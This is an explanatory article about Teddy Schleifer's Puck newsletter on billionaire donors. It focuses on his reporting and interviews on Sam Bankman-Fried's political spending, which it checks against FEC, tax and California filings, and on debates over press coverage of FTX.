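# Teddy Schleifer's Puck newsletter on billionaires, philanthropy and effective altruism money

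## The newsletter, its author and the donors it covered

The Stratosphere was a newsletter about how very rich people, most of them in technology, spend money on politics and philanthropy. Theodore (Teddy) Schleifer started it in 2021 and wrote it for Puck, a subscription news company, until he left for the New York Times in the spring of 2024. He covered many donors, including MacKenzie Scott, Peter Thiel and Laurene Powell Jobs, but kept returning to Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Both men's giving followed effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Puck charges for most of this work, so people without a subscription know it mainly from passages Schleifer posted elsewhere and other outlets' accounts.

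### How the newsletter began and when it ended

Schleifer came to the subject through campaign reporting. *NY Times hires Schleifer to cover politics and money* (Roush, 2024) prints a staff memo in which David Halbfinger, the political editor of the Times, traced Schleifer's career. Schleifer was an intern in the Times's Washington bureau in the summer of 2014, then went to the Houston Chronicle, where he broke the news of Ted Cruz's 2016 presidential bid. CNN hired him to cover that campaign and the big donors around it. He then moved to San Francisco and joined Recode, Vox's technology site. In the summer of 2021 he told Michael E. Hartmann of Philanthropy Daily that plenty of reporters in Washington covered money in politics, but few looked closely at what Silicon Valley gave. At Recode he grew interested in who manages a fortune once someone has made it, how the owner thinks about taxes,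 and what the owner feels obliged to do with the money.

Accounts of Puck's launch give different months because the company opened in stages. In April 2021, Axios' *Scoop* (2021) described a paid media venture that did not yet have a public name. On 7 June, *Schleifer departs Recode to launch media company* (Ahmed, 2021) reported that Schleifer was leaving to help build the new publication and was writing The Stratosphere in the meantime. The newsletter was already on Puck's web domain that month, although the site's front page showed only the words "Coming Soon", according to a Study Hall article republished as REDEF's *What the F\*ck is Puck?* (2021). The newsletter had also broken the news of a round of donations by MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Jeff Bezos, before they became public. In August, Puck put up a landing page, confirmed its name and announced its founding writers, as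 a second Axios *Scoop* (2021) reported. The full website opened on 13 September, with a paywall due later that month. Redwood City Pulse dated Puck's launch to June 2021, which fits the newsletter better than the company.

The newsletter ran into 2024, though it is sometimes dated 2021 to 2023. *DustinBucks* (Schleifer, 2024), about Moskovitz's election spending, appeared in Puck on 20 March 2024, and Puck's list of newsletters from about that spring still included The Stratosphere under its original name. Halbfinger's memo of 22 May credited Schleifer with stories from "the last few weeks" about technology leaders looking for ways to help Donald Trump.

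### A company that sells inside information

Joe Purzycki, Jon Kelly and Max Tcheyan founded Puck, and Liz Gough joined as a co-founder soon afterwards. They raised about $7 million from the private equity firm TPG and from 40 North Media, an affiliate of the building-materials company Standard Industries. David Winter, co-chief executive of Standard, and Jim Coulter of TPG joined the board. Coulter is a billionaire and so belongs to the group that Schleifer covered for Puck.

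Readers paid $100 a year for the newsletters and articles, or $250 for extras such as conference calls with the writers. Puck also sold sponsorships, with Amazon Studios and WarnerMedia among the first buyers. Its deal with its reporters set it apart from other companies. Each founding partner, including Schleifer, owned part of the business and earned a bonus based on the subscriptions and advertising he or she brought in, according to Bloomberg's *A New Media Startup Treats Reporters Like Social Media Influencers*. TheWrap's *Dylan Byers, Julia Ioffe, Pete Hamby Join Newly Named Puck News* quoted an announcement in which Matthew Belloni, Puck's Hollywood writer, called it a platform "owned and operated by the journalists themselves". This overstated the writers' ownership, since outside investors plainly held some of the company. Puck declined to tell Bloomberg how much its writers held.

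Schleifer told Niki Christoff, host of the podcast Tech'ed Up, in *Billionaires Playing Politics*, that a paid publication gave him a very different incentive from a free one, because once a week he had to write something people would pay for. He thought this made the work better. The incentive also favours exclusive details over slow explanation, and rich donors are among the customers for details about other donors. Schleifer said his boss joked that Puck was a publication for billionaires to read about their friends.

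Puck covers Silicon Valley, Hollywood, Washington and Wall Street, which it regards as four centres of power. Schleifer thought that at the very top they are "one world, not four worlds". He gave the example of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is friends with Hollywood agents, lobbies members of Congress and pitches companies to bankers. Puck's writers were meant to move in that world too. A New Yorker profile, excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022), called the tone "deliberately clubby". Politico's John Harris complained that newer outlets, including Puck, advertise their intimacy with the influential, whereas older newsrooms had relied on large audiences for their power. The criticism has some force for a beat like Schleifer's. A reporter who is close to donors and their advisers hears about gifts that appear in no filing, but the advisers can also use that closeness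 to get their version into print.

Puck had roughly 40,000 full-paying subscribers and passed $10 million in revenue in 2023, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Axios' *Puck poaches Leigh Ann Caldwell from Washington Post*.

### The two donors and their political vehicles

Bankman-Fried was the best-known practitioner of earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bankman-Fried studied physics at MIT and joined the trading firm Jane Street with that plan. He then started his own cryptocurrency trading firm and later FTX, which was handling tens of billions of dollars in trades a day by the time of the interview. He was already a large political donor. Fortune (2021) ranked him second among chief executives who had backed Joe Biden, for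 a gift of $5.2 million. Bankman-Fried rejected the idea that earning to give could excuse harmful ways of making the money, telling Fortune that being a bad actor and getting rich was not a good plan even if the riches went to good causes.

Schleifer's *The notorious S.B.F.* (February 2022) presented Sam Bankman-Fried, then 29, as typical of a new generation of mega-donors. That November his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and the staff of the FTX Future Fund, his grantmaking fund for long-term causes, resigned. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

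Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook and later co-founded Asana, a software company. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. One of its causes is AI safety, which covers research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. In early March 2024, Schleifer told Christoff he thought Moskovitz was by then the biggest funder of effective altruism. Schleifer contrasted Moskovitz with older Democratic donors, such as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who enjoy politics as a game. Moskovitz, he said, gave to Democrats as a way to "stave off the end of the world".

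American law limits what one person may give directly to a candidate, so donors on this scale use other vehicles, which differ in how much a reporter can see. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Bankman-Fried funded one, Protect Our Future, in the 2022 Democratic primaries. A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without naming its donors publicly. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran one, Guarding Against Pandemics, as a lobbying group. Dark money is political spending whose original source stays hidden. Some of it passes through super PACs, because a 501(c)(4) can give to a super PAC, whose filing then lists the nonprofit rather than the nonprofit's donors.

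A filing can also be misleading if a straw donor illegally gives someone else's money in his or her own name, because the public record then lists a person who did not supply the money. Donors may take advice on where to give from paid staff or from networks such as Mind the Gap, which Bankman-Fried's mother, Barbara Fried, co-founded to guide Democratic donors.

### Schleifer's account of his own approach

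Schleifer introduced himself to the movement in 2022 on the EA Forum, its main discussion site. Posting as Teddy, in *A new media outlet focused in part on philanthropy*, he called himself "EA-sympathetic" and described his beat in the readers' own terms, as how people with resources can do the most good. But he wrote that his main motivation was to give the public new information about a philanthropic sector that was less open than many people would like. When a reader pressed him on this, he answered that his primary "ideology" was "pro-transparency above all else".

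He had practical reasons for the emphasis. In the second part of his conversation with Hartmann, he explained that rich people in technology often do their philanthropy through a limited liability company or a family office. Unlike private foundations, these do not have to publish a tax return listing their grants. Donors told him they welcomed scrutiny but, "when push comes to shove", did not want it. In another interview, which a reader quoted beneath Teddy's post, he said wealthy people bristled at basic questions about how the charity was structured, how much they had given to a cause, and how their giving compared with their net worth. He said they thought of philanthropy as almost above journalism.

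Schleifer insisted that his questions were not accusations. He told Redwood City Pulse in 2022 that "billionaire influence" was, to him, a statement of fact, and that people could love or hate billionaires once they had the facts. He compared the word "billionaire" to a remark about the colour of his eyes in a conversation with Hartmann. But he was not entirely neutral. He also told Hartmann that power was collecting in a smaller and smaller group, which might allow nimbler answers to national problems but came close to "oligarchy or something like it". He admitted to Christoff that he liked and respected rich people who fought for their idea of a better world more than those who tended their yachts.

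Schleifer told Christoff that he concentrated on people who give money because gifts are the rawest form of influence and many of them are public, though he conceded that someone like Elon Musk could sway an election without donating. He tracked the advisers donors employed, since a donor with full-time political staff was probably going to spend $10 million or more in an election cycle. He warned that reporters make mega-donors look like savants carrying out perfect plans, when some of them see a senator's advertisement on Twitter and decide to send a million dollars.

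Schleifer directed his sharpest criticism at his own beat, telling Redwood City Pulse that coverage like his had probably overstated the power of billionaires and understated that of the much larger wealthy class beneath them. Someone worth $20 million or $30 million can give $50,000 to a candidate for a state legislature, hardly notice the expense, and perhaps decide the race. Wealthy people who buy houses with cash raise property prices for everyone around them. He made this point in passing and kept covering billionaires, though it is a serious objection to a newsletter about what he called the 0.001% and fits poorly with Puck's premise.

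### How effective altruists received him

The first replies on the Forum were mostly friendly. One reader wrote that the movement needed more and better outside scrutiny, because so much of the criticism it received was either silly or too general to help. This reader wanted someone who took the ideas seriously, kept a critical distance and was willing to question the big players. Another reader had looked up two of Schleifer's free articles. One was an interview with Bankman-Fried, which the reader thought fair and "neutral-to-positive". The other was about a cryptocurrency gift to Covid relief in India from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. The reader noticed that the article focused more on the gift's odd form, and on the 35% of its value lost before the charities received it, than on which charities they were.

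Others were wary. One commenter warned, "FYI anything you write to Teddy could end up in an article," and advised people to read his work before engaging. The commenter also said the post made him sound more EA than he was. Someone else objected to the original title, which had called Puck an outlet focused on philanthropy. Schleifer conceded the point and added the words "in part".

Both reactions returned when FTX failed. Schleifer went back to the Forum with a new story about what the failure meant for Bankman-Fried's giving, and offered anonymity to anyone who would talk. One reader replied with a reminder that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in the movement, publishes advice on dealing with journalists. Another accepted the reminder but called Schleifer a good journalist and said his latest piece seemed balanced and accurate. After he later interviewed Bankman-Fried,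 readers thanked him for his questions, and one defended the paywall by saying that not every reporter on EA is funded by a philanthropist. The early compliments deserve some caution because they came from members of the movement Bankman-Fried was funding. The portrait they called fair in 2022 was mildly favourable to a man whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

### The move to the Times

In his memo, Halbfinger made Schleifer's coverage of Bankman-Fried a large part of the case for hiring him. He wrote that Schleifer had become, "somewhat accidentally" in Schleifer's own phrase, the world's foremost expert on the political and philanthropic side of the Bankman-Fried story. According to the memo, Schleifer spent about a year after the indictment trying to publish something new every week on the influence operation. Halbfinger was announcing a new colleague and so was not a neutral judge,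 but his description of Schleifer's output is specific enough to check.

Schleifer joined the Politics desk as a correspondent based in Washington on 3 June 2024. He was to lead the paper's campaign-finance coverage through the November election, which freed his colleague Rebecca Davis O'Brien to concentrate on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign. He was also to work with the Business and Tech desks before and after the vote.

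## What public records showed about Bankman-Fried's political money

In November 2022, days after FTX failed, Schleifer estimated that Sam Bankman-Fried had spent up to $100 million on politics in three years. He acknowledged in *The Bankman-Fried Mystique*, a Puck conversation with the company's co-founder Jon Kelly, that the figure rested on "some reporting and informed speculation". Some of Bankman-Fried's spending appeared in public filings, but much of the rest had gone to Guarding Against Pandemics, his brother Gabe's lobbying group.

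### What the filings contain

The Federal Election Commission publishes the donor's name, the date and the amount of each sizeable gift to a federal candidate or super PAC. These records let outsiders trace donations to the super PAC Protect Our Future. Bankman-Fried gave it $9 million in February 2022 and $4 million more in March, according to a May 2022 story by Schleifer that Election Law Blog excerpted. States keep separate records for ballot measures. In California, a nonprofit that contributes to a ballot campaign may have to report where it got the money.

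A 501(c)(4) also files a yearly tax return. The public version lists its revenue, spending, officers' pay and the grants it made, but it omits donors' names and appears late. The tax authorities received Guarding Against Pandemics' 2021 return on 15 November 2022 and its 2022 return a year later, according to the group's profile on Cause IQ, a site that compiles nonprofit data. The group's 2022 accounts were not yet public when Schleifer did his sum.

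The returns show much more about where the money went. Guarding Against Pandemics said that preventing another pandemic was its "one and only goal". But its entry on Intellispect, another site that republishes returns, shows that in 2022 it gave $1.6 million to FWD.us, which lobbies on immigration, and $150,000 to the abortion-rights group NARAL Pro-Choice America. Its largest grant, $7.55 million, went to Planning for Tomorrow, a second nonprofit that Gabe Bankman-Fried directed.

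### Adding up the $100 million

Schleifer's tally of Bankman-Fried's political money came to "north of $80 million". It included roughly $40 million in disclosed contributions in 2022, $10 million that Bankman-Fried and his trading firm, Alameda Research, gave to a Democratic super PAC in 2020, and $12 million that he spent on a California ballot initiative. It also included the about $22 million that Guarding Against Pandemics received in 2021, "most of which probably came from S.B.F."

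The four amounts, counted in full, total $84 million, which leaves at least $16 million of the estimate unaccounted for. Even the claim of more than $80 million is correct only if Bankman-Fried gave over $18 million of the lobbying group's $22 million, though Schleifer noted in the same answer that the group had other donors.

The donations recorded for 2020 fit Schleifer's account of a joint $10 million. SomaliScan's *Alameda Research LLC*, a compilation of government data, lists gifts of $5 million and $240,000 from Alameda to one federal committee that October, but identifies the committee only by registration number. InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups, lists another $5 million that Bankman-Fried personally gave that year to Future Forward USA, a Democratic super PAC.

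Schleifer's reporting on the lobbying group, whose 2021 revenue was $22.7 million, was also close to accurate. He had reported that the group spent $3 million on a townhouse, and accounts reproduced by Siviq show that it held $3.2 million in land, buildings and equipment at the start of 2023. During that year, the federal government moved the property into escrow pending litigation, and the group wrote it off as a loss. The group's total revenue that year was $25.

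### The California money

The ballot initiative is the weak point in the tally. It would have added a 0.75% tax on personal income above $5 million for ten years, raising between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year. Half the money would have gone to a new state institute to detect and prevent outbreaks, and half to public health programmes and safer school buildings. KFF Health News' *Tech Titans Want the Richest Californians to Pay for Pandemic Preparedness* reported in the spring of 2022 that Gabe Bankman-Fried had raised $12 million for the campaign from his brother's trading firm.

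That May, Schleifer wrote that the $12 million came from "the Bankman-Frieds' pandemic lobbying group", meaning Guarding Against Pandemics. In November he counted the $12 million as one item and the group's revenue as another. If the group received the money from Bankman-Fried's firm and passed it on, both items included some of the same dollars.

A donor list from California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC 2022) shows that the money did take this route. Alameda gave $12,007,585 to Guarding Against Pandemics, which gave exactly that sum to the campaign committee, Californians Against Pandemics. The commission reports a headline total of $44.4 million in support for the measure, which has the same flaw as Schleifer's tally. According to a note on the list, the commission's total includes both the original gifts and the transfers they funded. The original donors gave about $22.3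 million.

How much Schleifer counted twice depends on when Alameda paid Guarding Against Pandemics, because his tally used the group's revenue for 2021 alone. The payments came in late 2021 and early 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). The campaign committee's tax return, also on Intellispect, narrows this down a little. The committee raised $10 million in 2021, half of it from Open Philanthropy's political arm. Guarding Against Pandemics was the only other large donor, so it presumably gave the other $5 million that year and about $7 million in 2022. But Alameda could have paid the group well before the group paid the campaign, since the group ended 2021 with $11.7 million in assets.

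The overlap was therefore probably between $5 million and $12 million, and the available filings don't allow a narrower estimate. Subtracting it reduces Schleifer's $84 million to between $72 million and $79 million, which is below the "north of $80 million" figure.

The rest of the campaign's money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Tuna. Schleifer wrote in May that Moskovitz's philanthropy had given $9.5 million. The state list shows $9.5 million from Tuna and $750,000 from Moskovitz going to the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which passed $10.1 million to the campaign. Most of what Schleifer credited to Moskovitz's philanthropy was therefore in Tuna's name. Open Philanthropy reported giving $11.1 million over two years on a grant page updated that July. The figures differ partly because gifts were still arriving in the spring.

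Schleifer also wrote in May that the initiative would be on the ballot that fall, but it never was. The campaign collected about a million signatures but submitted them on 1 July 2022, one day late, which pushed the measure back to 2024. Its backers said they had missed the deadline intentionally, and they were still negotiating with Governor Gavin Newsom's administration for public health money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s public health tax is dead for the year* (2022). Schleifer called the episode an "act of self-sabotage" by Bankman-Fried's team. Both accounts can be true, because a deliberate delay can still be a mistake. The delay left the campaign needing money after its largest backer had gone bankrupt. The proponents withdrew the measure in June 2024, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Provide Funding for Pandemic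 Detection and Prevention* (2024).

### What the tally left out

Schleifer's sum counted some money twice, but it was still too low because it left out a larger amount, another $23.7 million that Guarding Against Pandemics took in during 2022. He could not have learned that figure from a tax return at the time. When both years are included, the California money should not be added separately, because it is already part of the group's revenue.

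| Item (millions of dollars) | Schleifer's tally | Ceiling using later returns |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed contributions, 2022 | 40 | 40 |
| Democratic super PAC, 2020 | 10 | 10 |
| California initiative | 12 | included below |
| Guarding Against Pandemics, 2021 | 22 | 22.7 |
| Guarding Against Pandemics, 2022 | not counted | 23.7 |
| Total | 84 | 96.4 |

The second total is an upper limit because it counts all the money the group received as Bankman-Fried's, and some of it was not. The Forward Majority Fund, for example, gave the group $1 million. Planning for Tomorrow, which received the $7.55 million grant, also gave the group $2.7 million, according to Cause IQ. When two nonprofits under the same director send each other money, both can report revenue without anyone having made a new gift. If Bankman-Fried supplied only a little over half of the group's revenue, which would still be "most"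 of it, the total drops to about $73 million.

So "up to $100 million" was a reasonable upper limit, although the items Schleifer listed did not add up to it. The public returns can't establish the true figure because they omit the names of the group's donors.

### The claims about Biden and the Democrats

Schleifer also used his accounting to correct Republicans. Right-wing media were repeating that Bankman-Fried had been the "second biggest donor to Biden" in 2020. Schleifer said he was not, but did not name the people who had given more.

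Schleifer also pointed out that $27 million of the $40 million disclosed in 2022 went to Bankman-Fried's own super PAC for use in Democratic primaries, leaving about $13 million for everything else. About half of the $27 million supported one candidate in Oregon, Carrick Flynn. Money spent in a primary helps one Democrat beat another, so it is a poor measure of support for the party. Schleifer thought Democrats had been excited mainly by what Bankman-Fried might give in later years. He had heard many stories of people trying to get Bankman-Fried's money but relatively few of people succeeding.

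Schleifer was also impatient with other reporters, many of whom were pressing members of Congress to give away contributions of $2,900, then the most one person could give a candidate for a single election. He called that "basically a pittance". He was right about the scale, but these small contributions had one advantage for reporters, because public records named both the donor and the recipient.

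### Whose money it was

Republicans also received money from Ryan Salame, an FTX executive. He founded the super PAC American Dream Federal Action and, in Schleifer's words, "spent $24 million of his own money" to support Republican candidates. He also gave to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and to the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, and he helped his girlfriend, Michelle Bond, run for Congress on Long Island.

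Schleifer could not have confirmed from campaign filings that the money was Salame's own. A super PAC reports who made a contribution, and it depends largely on the donor for that information. Suppose a company transfers $10 million to an executive, describes it as a loan, and tells him which committee should get it. He is then a straw donor, but the FEC entry is identical to the one for a $10 million gift from his own savings, including the employer and the date. An investigator needs bank records, private messages or testimony from someone involved to tell the two apart, and a reporter working from the filings has none of these.

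Schleifer had a reason to be careful. He reported in the same answer that some of Bankman-Fried's personal political advisers had told Salame how best to give to Republicans, and he ended by saying there had been "a lot of FTX cash flowing both ways". If the money was FTX's, Salame was not simply giving his own, and the filings showed only that he was the donor of record.

At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, former employees testified that he had directed them to use cash from FTX customers' accounts for several purposes, including political contributions linked to Alameda, the Los Angeles Times reported. Prosecutors said he had taken at least $10 billion from customers and investors. The testimony casts doubt on the California money in particular. The state's filings named both the nonprofit that gave to the campaign and the company that gave to the nonprofit, which is more than federal tax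 returns disclose, but they could not show whose cash the company was using.

On 2 December 2022 Schleifer published a story about money outside the filings. According to its summary in Puck, Bankman-Fried "gave some dark-money to Republicans, too", because he cared about power and relevance. The summary gave no amount, and Schleifer's tally from the previous month had included no Republican money identified as coming from Bankman-Fried himself. Any that he gave through Guarding Against Pandemics is already counted in the group's revenue, but gifts through another nonprofit would be additional and could bring the total above $96 million.

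In February 2023 FTX, by then in bankruptcy, sent politicians confidential letters telling them to repay $93 million in donations from Bankman-Fried and others, Fortune reported. That figure does not confirm Schleifer's estimate, because it covers gifts from several people, while his covers only Bankman-Fried's spending and includes a lobbying group and a ballot measure. In November 2023 it was still unclear whether FTX's creditors would also pursue contributions made through Alameda. The California campaign had only $78.56 left for them to recover.

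## What Bankman-Fried said in interviews

Schleifer interviewed Bankman-Fried repeatedly to learn his reasons for giving, first when FTX was booming and later when Bankman-Fried was awaiting trial for fraud. The interviews explained his political aims far better than campaign filings could, because filings do not record why a donor gave. The interviews from before FTX's collapse did not help expose the fraud.

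### The Biden donor

In March 2021 Recode, where Schleifer still worked, ran his *How a crypto billionaire decided to become one of Biden’s biggest donors* (2021). New York magazine had profiled "that mysterious Biden donor" a month earlier, in *127 Minutes With… Sam Bankman-Fried* (Wallace, 2021). Bankman-Fried, who said he made money in order to give it away, told Schleifer he thought he would be most useful to the new administration if it ever wanted an expert on regulating crypto, his own industry, though he doubted that Biden would put much thought into the subject. Jewish Insider's *The young crypto billionaire who wants to change political fundraising* (2021) quoted the remark that summer, when FTX was handling nearly $11 billion in trades a day.

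The EA Forum reader who thought one of Schleifer's free interviews fair was probably describing this one. According to that reader, Schleifer asked why earning to give was so extreme compared with ordinary corporate giving, and raised the common criticism that effective altruists consider race too little when deciding what to fund. Both questions challenged how Bankman-Fried spent his fortune, but neither addressed where it came from.

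Interviewers already had a reason to ask where the money came from. The Block's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried is among Joe Biden’s top contributors* (2020) reported that he had confirmed to a cryptocurrency news site in November 2020 that he made the Biden donation through Alameda, his trading firm. The connection between the firm and his political giving was therefore public two years before FTX failed. An interviewer could have asked whether Alameda's money was his to give, and what the firm had to do with FTX's customers. He might well have lied, and the 2020 gift may have been proper.

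Schleifer wrote about Bankman-Fried again at Puck on 16 February 2022, in "The notorious S.B.F.", whose summary called him a "crypto zillionaire". The following month Schleifer discussed his beat on a philanthropy podcast, in the episode *Teddy Schleifer* (2022). The topics included how seriously to take crypto wealth, whether crypto philanthropy differed from the traditional kind, and why so many Silicon Valley donors favoured effective altruism.

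### Twelve million dollars for Carrick Flynn

The most informative interview took place late on a Monday night in May 2022, just before Oregon's Democratic primary. Bankman-Fried, at home in the Bahamas, explained why he had spent about $12 million trying to elect Carrick Flynn, a complete unknown he had never met, to Congress. Schleifer wrote in the story, which Election Law Blog excerpted, that no single outside group had ever spent so much on one House primary.

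The plan grew out of a failed lobbying effort in the summer of 2021, when Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe asked Congress for $30 billion to prepare for future epidemics. That year's big spending bill contained far less, and Senator Joe Manchin then blocked the bill. The brothers and their advisers came up with two alternatives, the California ballot initiative and an effort to elect a few members of Congress who would put pandemics ahead of every other issue. After talking it over with Gabe and a political adviser, Michael Sadowsky, Bankman-Fried started Protect Our Future and put $13 million into it within two months.

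The super PAC's filing had at first obscured this by listing $14 million from Prime Trust, a Nevada financial technology company. When Politico reported the company as the source, a Prime Trust spokesperson said the money was not the company's, according to the Politico story excerpted by Election Law Blog. Politico then identified the donor as the billionaire founder of a crypto exchange and added that the amount was not $14 million either, which fits Schleifer's lower figure.

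Flynn suited Protect Our Future's team best of the 20 candidates it endorsed. He had lobbied for the pandemic measures in the failed bill, and he said pandemic preparedness was the core reason he was running. He had never run for office. He had previously researched AI policy, including at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre with close ties to effective altruism.

Bankman-Fried told Schleifer why one seat in the House could be worth so much. He said that pandemic preparedness had no organised enemies and that legislators had not decided against it. "Instead, the default for everything is inaction," he said. If he is right, the cause needs someone in Congress who will keep raising it until colleagues with no strong view agree, rather than a majority of enthusiasts. Spending heavily on a campaign can then look worthwhile even when success is unlikely. For example, if electing Flynn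 raised the chance of a $30 billion programme by 0.05 percentage points, the expected gain in pandemic spending would be $15 million, more than the campaign cost.

The argument doesn't account for the reaction that campaign money can provoke. A cause with no enemies may gain some when a billionaire in the Bahamas spends a record sum to support a stranger. Schleifer reported that Bankman-Fried's philosophy had produced "money-hungry excitement and deep suspicion" among Democrats. Flynn lost the primary to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, though some other endorsed candidates won theirs the same day. Schleifer thought the race could have been a turning point for Bankman-Fried as a donor.

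Campaign filings could not have supplied most of this, because the FEC does not ask donors whether they have met the candidate, who advised them, or what they tried first. But Schleifer also wrote that Bankman-Fried was spending "his own money", an assumption he repeated in November about Ryan Salame, the FTX executive who gave to Republicans.

### After the bankruptcy

Schleifer interviewed Bankman-Fried again after FTX failed, apparently in early December 2022, before his arrest. He asked much harder questions than before, some of which a reader copied beneath the post announcing the interview. Bankman-Fried's mother, Barbara Fried, had once called him a "take-no-prisoners utilitarian", someone who judges actions strictly by their results. Schleifer asked whether his good intentions were therefore irrelevant. Bankman-Fried largely agreed, saying that intent mattered as a guide to future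 conduct but did not change the fact that many people got hurt.

Schleifer then asked about Will MacAskill, the philosopher who had been Bankman-Fried's mentor in effective altruism and had since disavowed him. Bankman-Fried said the two had not talked. He paused for five seconds, said he didn't blame MacAskill, and took another 20 seconds and several false starts to say how bad he felt about the damage to the movement. When Schleifer asked whether he deserved jail on moral grounds, Bankman-Fried said that was not up to him.

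Schleifer's best question was how far Bankman-Fried's image and donations had given him cover. "Gave me cover to do what, though?" Bankman-Fried replied, then said corporate social responsibility was empty, a "dumb game" that every company played. This avoided the question, and Schleifer had made it easier to avoid by acknowledging, as he asked, that Bankman-Fried denied any intentional wrongdoing. In the passages the reader copied, Schleifer did not ask how customers' deposits had reached Alameda.

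The Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December, and ten days later he was on bail at his parents' house in California, where Schleifer visited him. Puck published the interview on Tuesday 10 January 2023, judging by the date of *SBF, who was once worth $26 billion, says he tried to survive* (2023), which described it the next day. Puck also ran an interview by another of its writers, William Cohan, who met Bankman-Fried in a Brooklyn detention centre in May 2024 and recalled the visit in *Inside S.B.F.’s Legal Bunker* (Cohan, 2024).

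Other outlets mostly repeated anecdotes from Schleifer's visit. Bankman-Fried, a vegan, had tried to live on peanut butter in a Bahamian prison. Security guards had turned away someone who wanted to make a citizen's arrest, which puzzled Bankman-Fried because, he said, "I've already been arrested." Business Insider's *Sam Bankman-Fried says guards outside his parents' house stopped a vigilante* (2023) also reported the more useful detail that he had not spoken to his former girlfriend, Caroline Ellison, or FTX co-founder Gary Wang, both of whom later testified against him.

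Bankman-Fried gave so many interviews that one at the house was not much of an exclusive. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the crypto industry, had already listed a media tour that included eleven hours with one Bloomberg reporter. He was trying to win over the public before his trial, and a defence lawyer told Gura (2023) that every defence lawyer would advise against this. Guzman's *The Surprising Defense Sam Bankman-Fried Tells Me He’s Taking to Court* reports that a court hearing that summer revealed more than 1,000 calls with members of the media. He also showed a New York Times reporter some of Ellison's private writings, which prosecutors called witness intimidation. Citation Needed's *Issue 36* recounts that the judge, Lewis Kaplan, did not accept that this was a legitimate exercise of free speech and sent him to jail that August.

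Some interviewers gave him even more control. Mother Jones reported that Tiffany Fong, who said she was not a journalist, recorded a call with him after the collapse and told another interviewer that parts had been cut at his request.

### His account and the evidence at trial

In 2021 Bankman-Fried told Fortune that being a bad actor was a poor plan. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, and the judges wrote that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their funds were safe. They listed political contributions, property and investments among the things he bought with customers' money, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Schleifer had treated the contributions as a clue to what Bankman-Fried believed. The ruling does not trace the $12 million spent on Flynn,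 but it makes it unsafe to describe that money as Bankman-Fried's own.

After the collapse, Bankman-Fried told interviewers that he had not meant to hurt anyone, which was also a weaker defence than it sounded. ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, a summary of the ruling, explains that prosecutors did not have to prove he wanted customers to lose money, and that any belief they would be repaid was immaterial. He could have been telling interviewers the truth and still have been guilty, because someone can deceive people about what he is doing with their money while sincerely expecting to return it. Interviewers would have tested him more by asking what he had told customers about Alameda than by asking how he felt.

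Even that might not have worked. In May 2022, Schleifer didn't have the company's records or the testimony of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues. Prosecutors had both at the trial, and Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried still repeatedly committed perjury.

Barbara Fried rejects the verdict. In March 2026, before the appeals court ruled, she argued in *Breaking My Silence* (Fried, 2026) that Alameda had borrowed the money under FTX's terms of service, that the assets to repay it had always existed, and that 98% of customers had already got their money back. At sentencing, Kaplan had refused to give her son credit for the prospect of such recoveries.

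Bankman-Fried's account of his politics changed too. In March 2025 he told Tucker Carlson that by 2022 he was privately giving Republicans as much as he publicly gave Democrats. Fortune (2025) noted that he seemed to be seeking a pardon from Donald Trump at the time, so he had a motive to exaggerate. But the claim has some support. Schleifer had reported in December 2022 that Bankman-Fried gave Republicans dark money, and Ferguson et al., in a working paper on crypto's political spending, argue that reporters who saw FTX as lopsidedly Democratic relied on incomplete tallies.

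### Whether reporters went easy on him

Within days of FTX's bankruptcy, the technology journalist Eric Newcomer argued on a podcast with Schleifer as the guest that reporters had been biased in Bankman-Fried's favour. He thought they had trusted Bankman-Fried because of his effective altruism, pedigree, professed scepticism about crypto and Democratic politics, and had been much more suspicious of the rival exchange Binance. He did not think the bias was corrupt or even conscious, and he did not expect reporters to uncover every scandal. He was more forgiving of the federal government, because he thought it could hardly have singled out FTX when the company's own investors seemed to know nothing.

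Others were blunter. Ari Paul, writing for the media watchdog FAIR, accused reporters of celebrating FTX instead of investigating it. Jeff John Roberts, an editor at Fortune who had spent more than an hour with Bankman-Fried that July, admitted in *How SBF fooled everyone* (Roberts, 2022) that he had been taken in. But the short-seller Marc Cohodes, who profits when a company's value falls, told Puck that he had begun to doubt FTX about a year before, at the height of its success.

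Schleifer has a reasonable defence. He covered donations, not exchange accounting, and no political reporter could see the company records that held the decisive evidence. He also told readers about Democrats' suspicion six months before the collapse, but that suspicion was about a rich newcomer's influence on the party and gave readers no reason to worry about customers' deposits.

The New Yorker's December 2022 profile described Puck's closeness to its subjects, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Puck's co-founder Jon Kelly told the magazine that "elite journalists are our influencers", a line Harris quoted as a boast. Harris also complained that Puck wrote as much about the president of CNN as about a possible conflict with China. Such access provides details like the stir-fry in the Bahamas, which made Bankman-Fried vivid and rather likeable but had no bearing on whether he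 could afford the campaign.

Barbara Fried makes the opposite complaint, that almost every reporter presumed her son guilty after November 2022. This complaint is hard to separate from her belief in his innocence. She also writes that everyone wanted to know how it felt to fall so far and nobody wanted to hear his explanation, which fairly describes what other outlets took from Schleifer's visit to the house.

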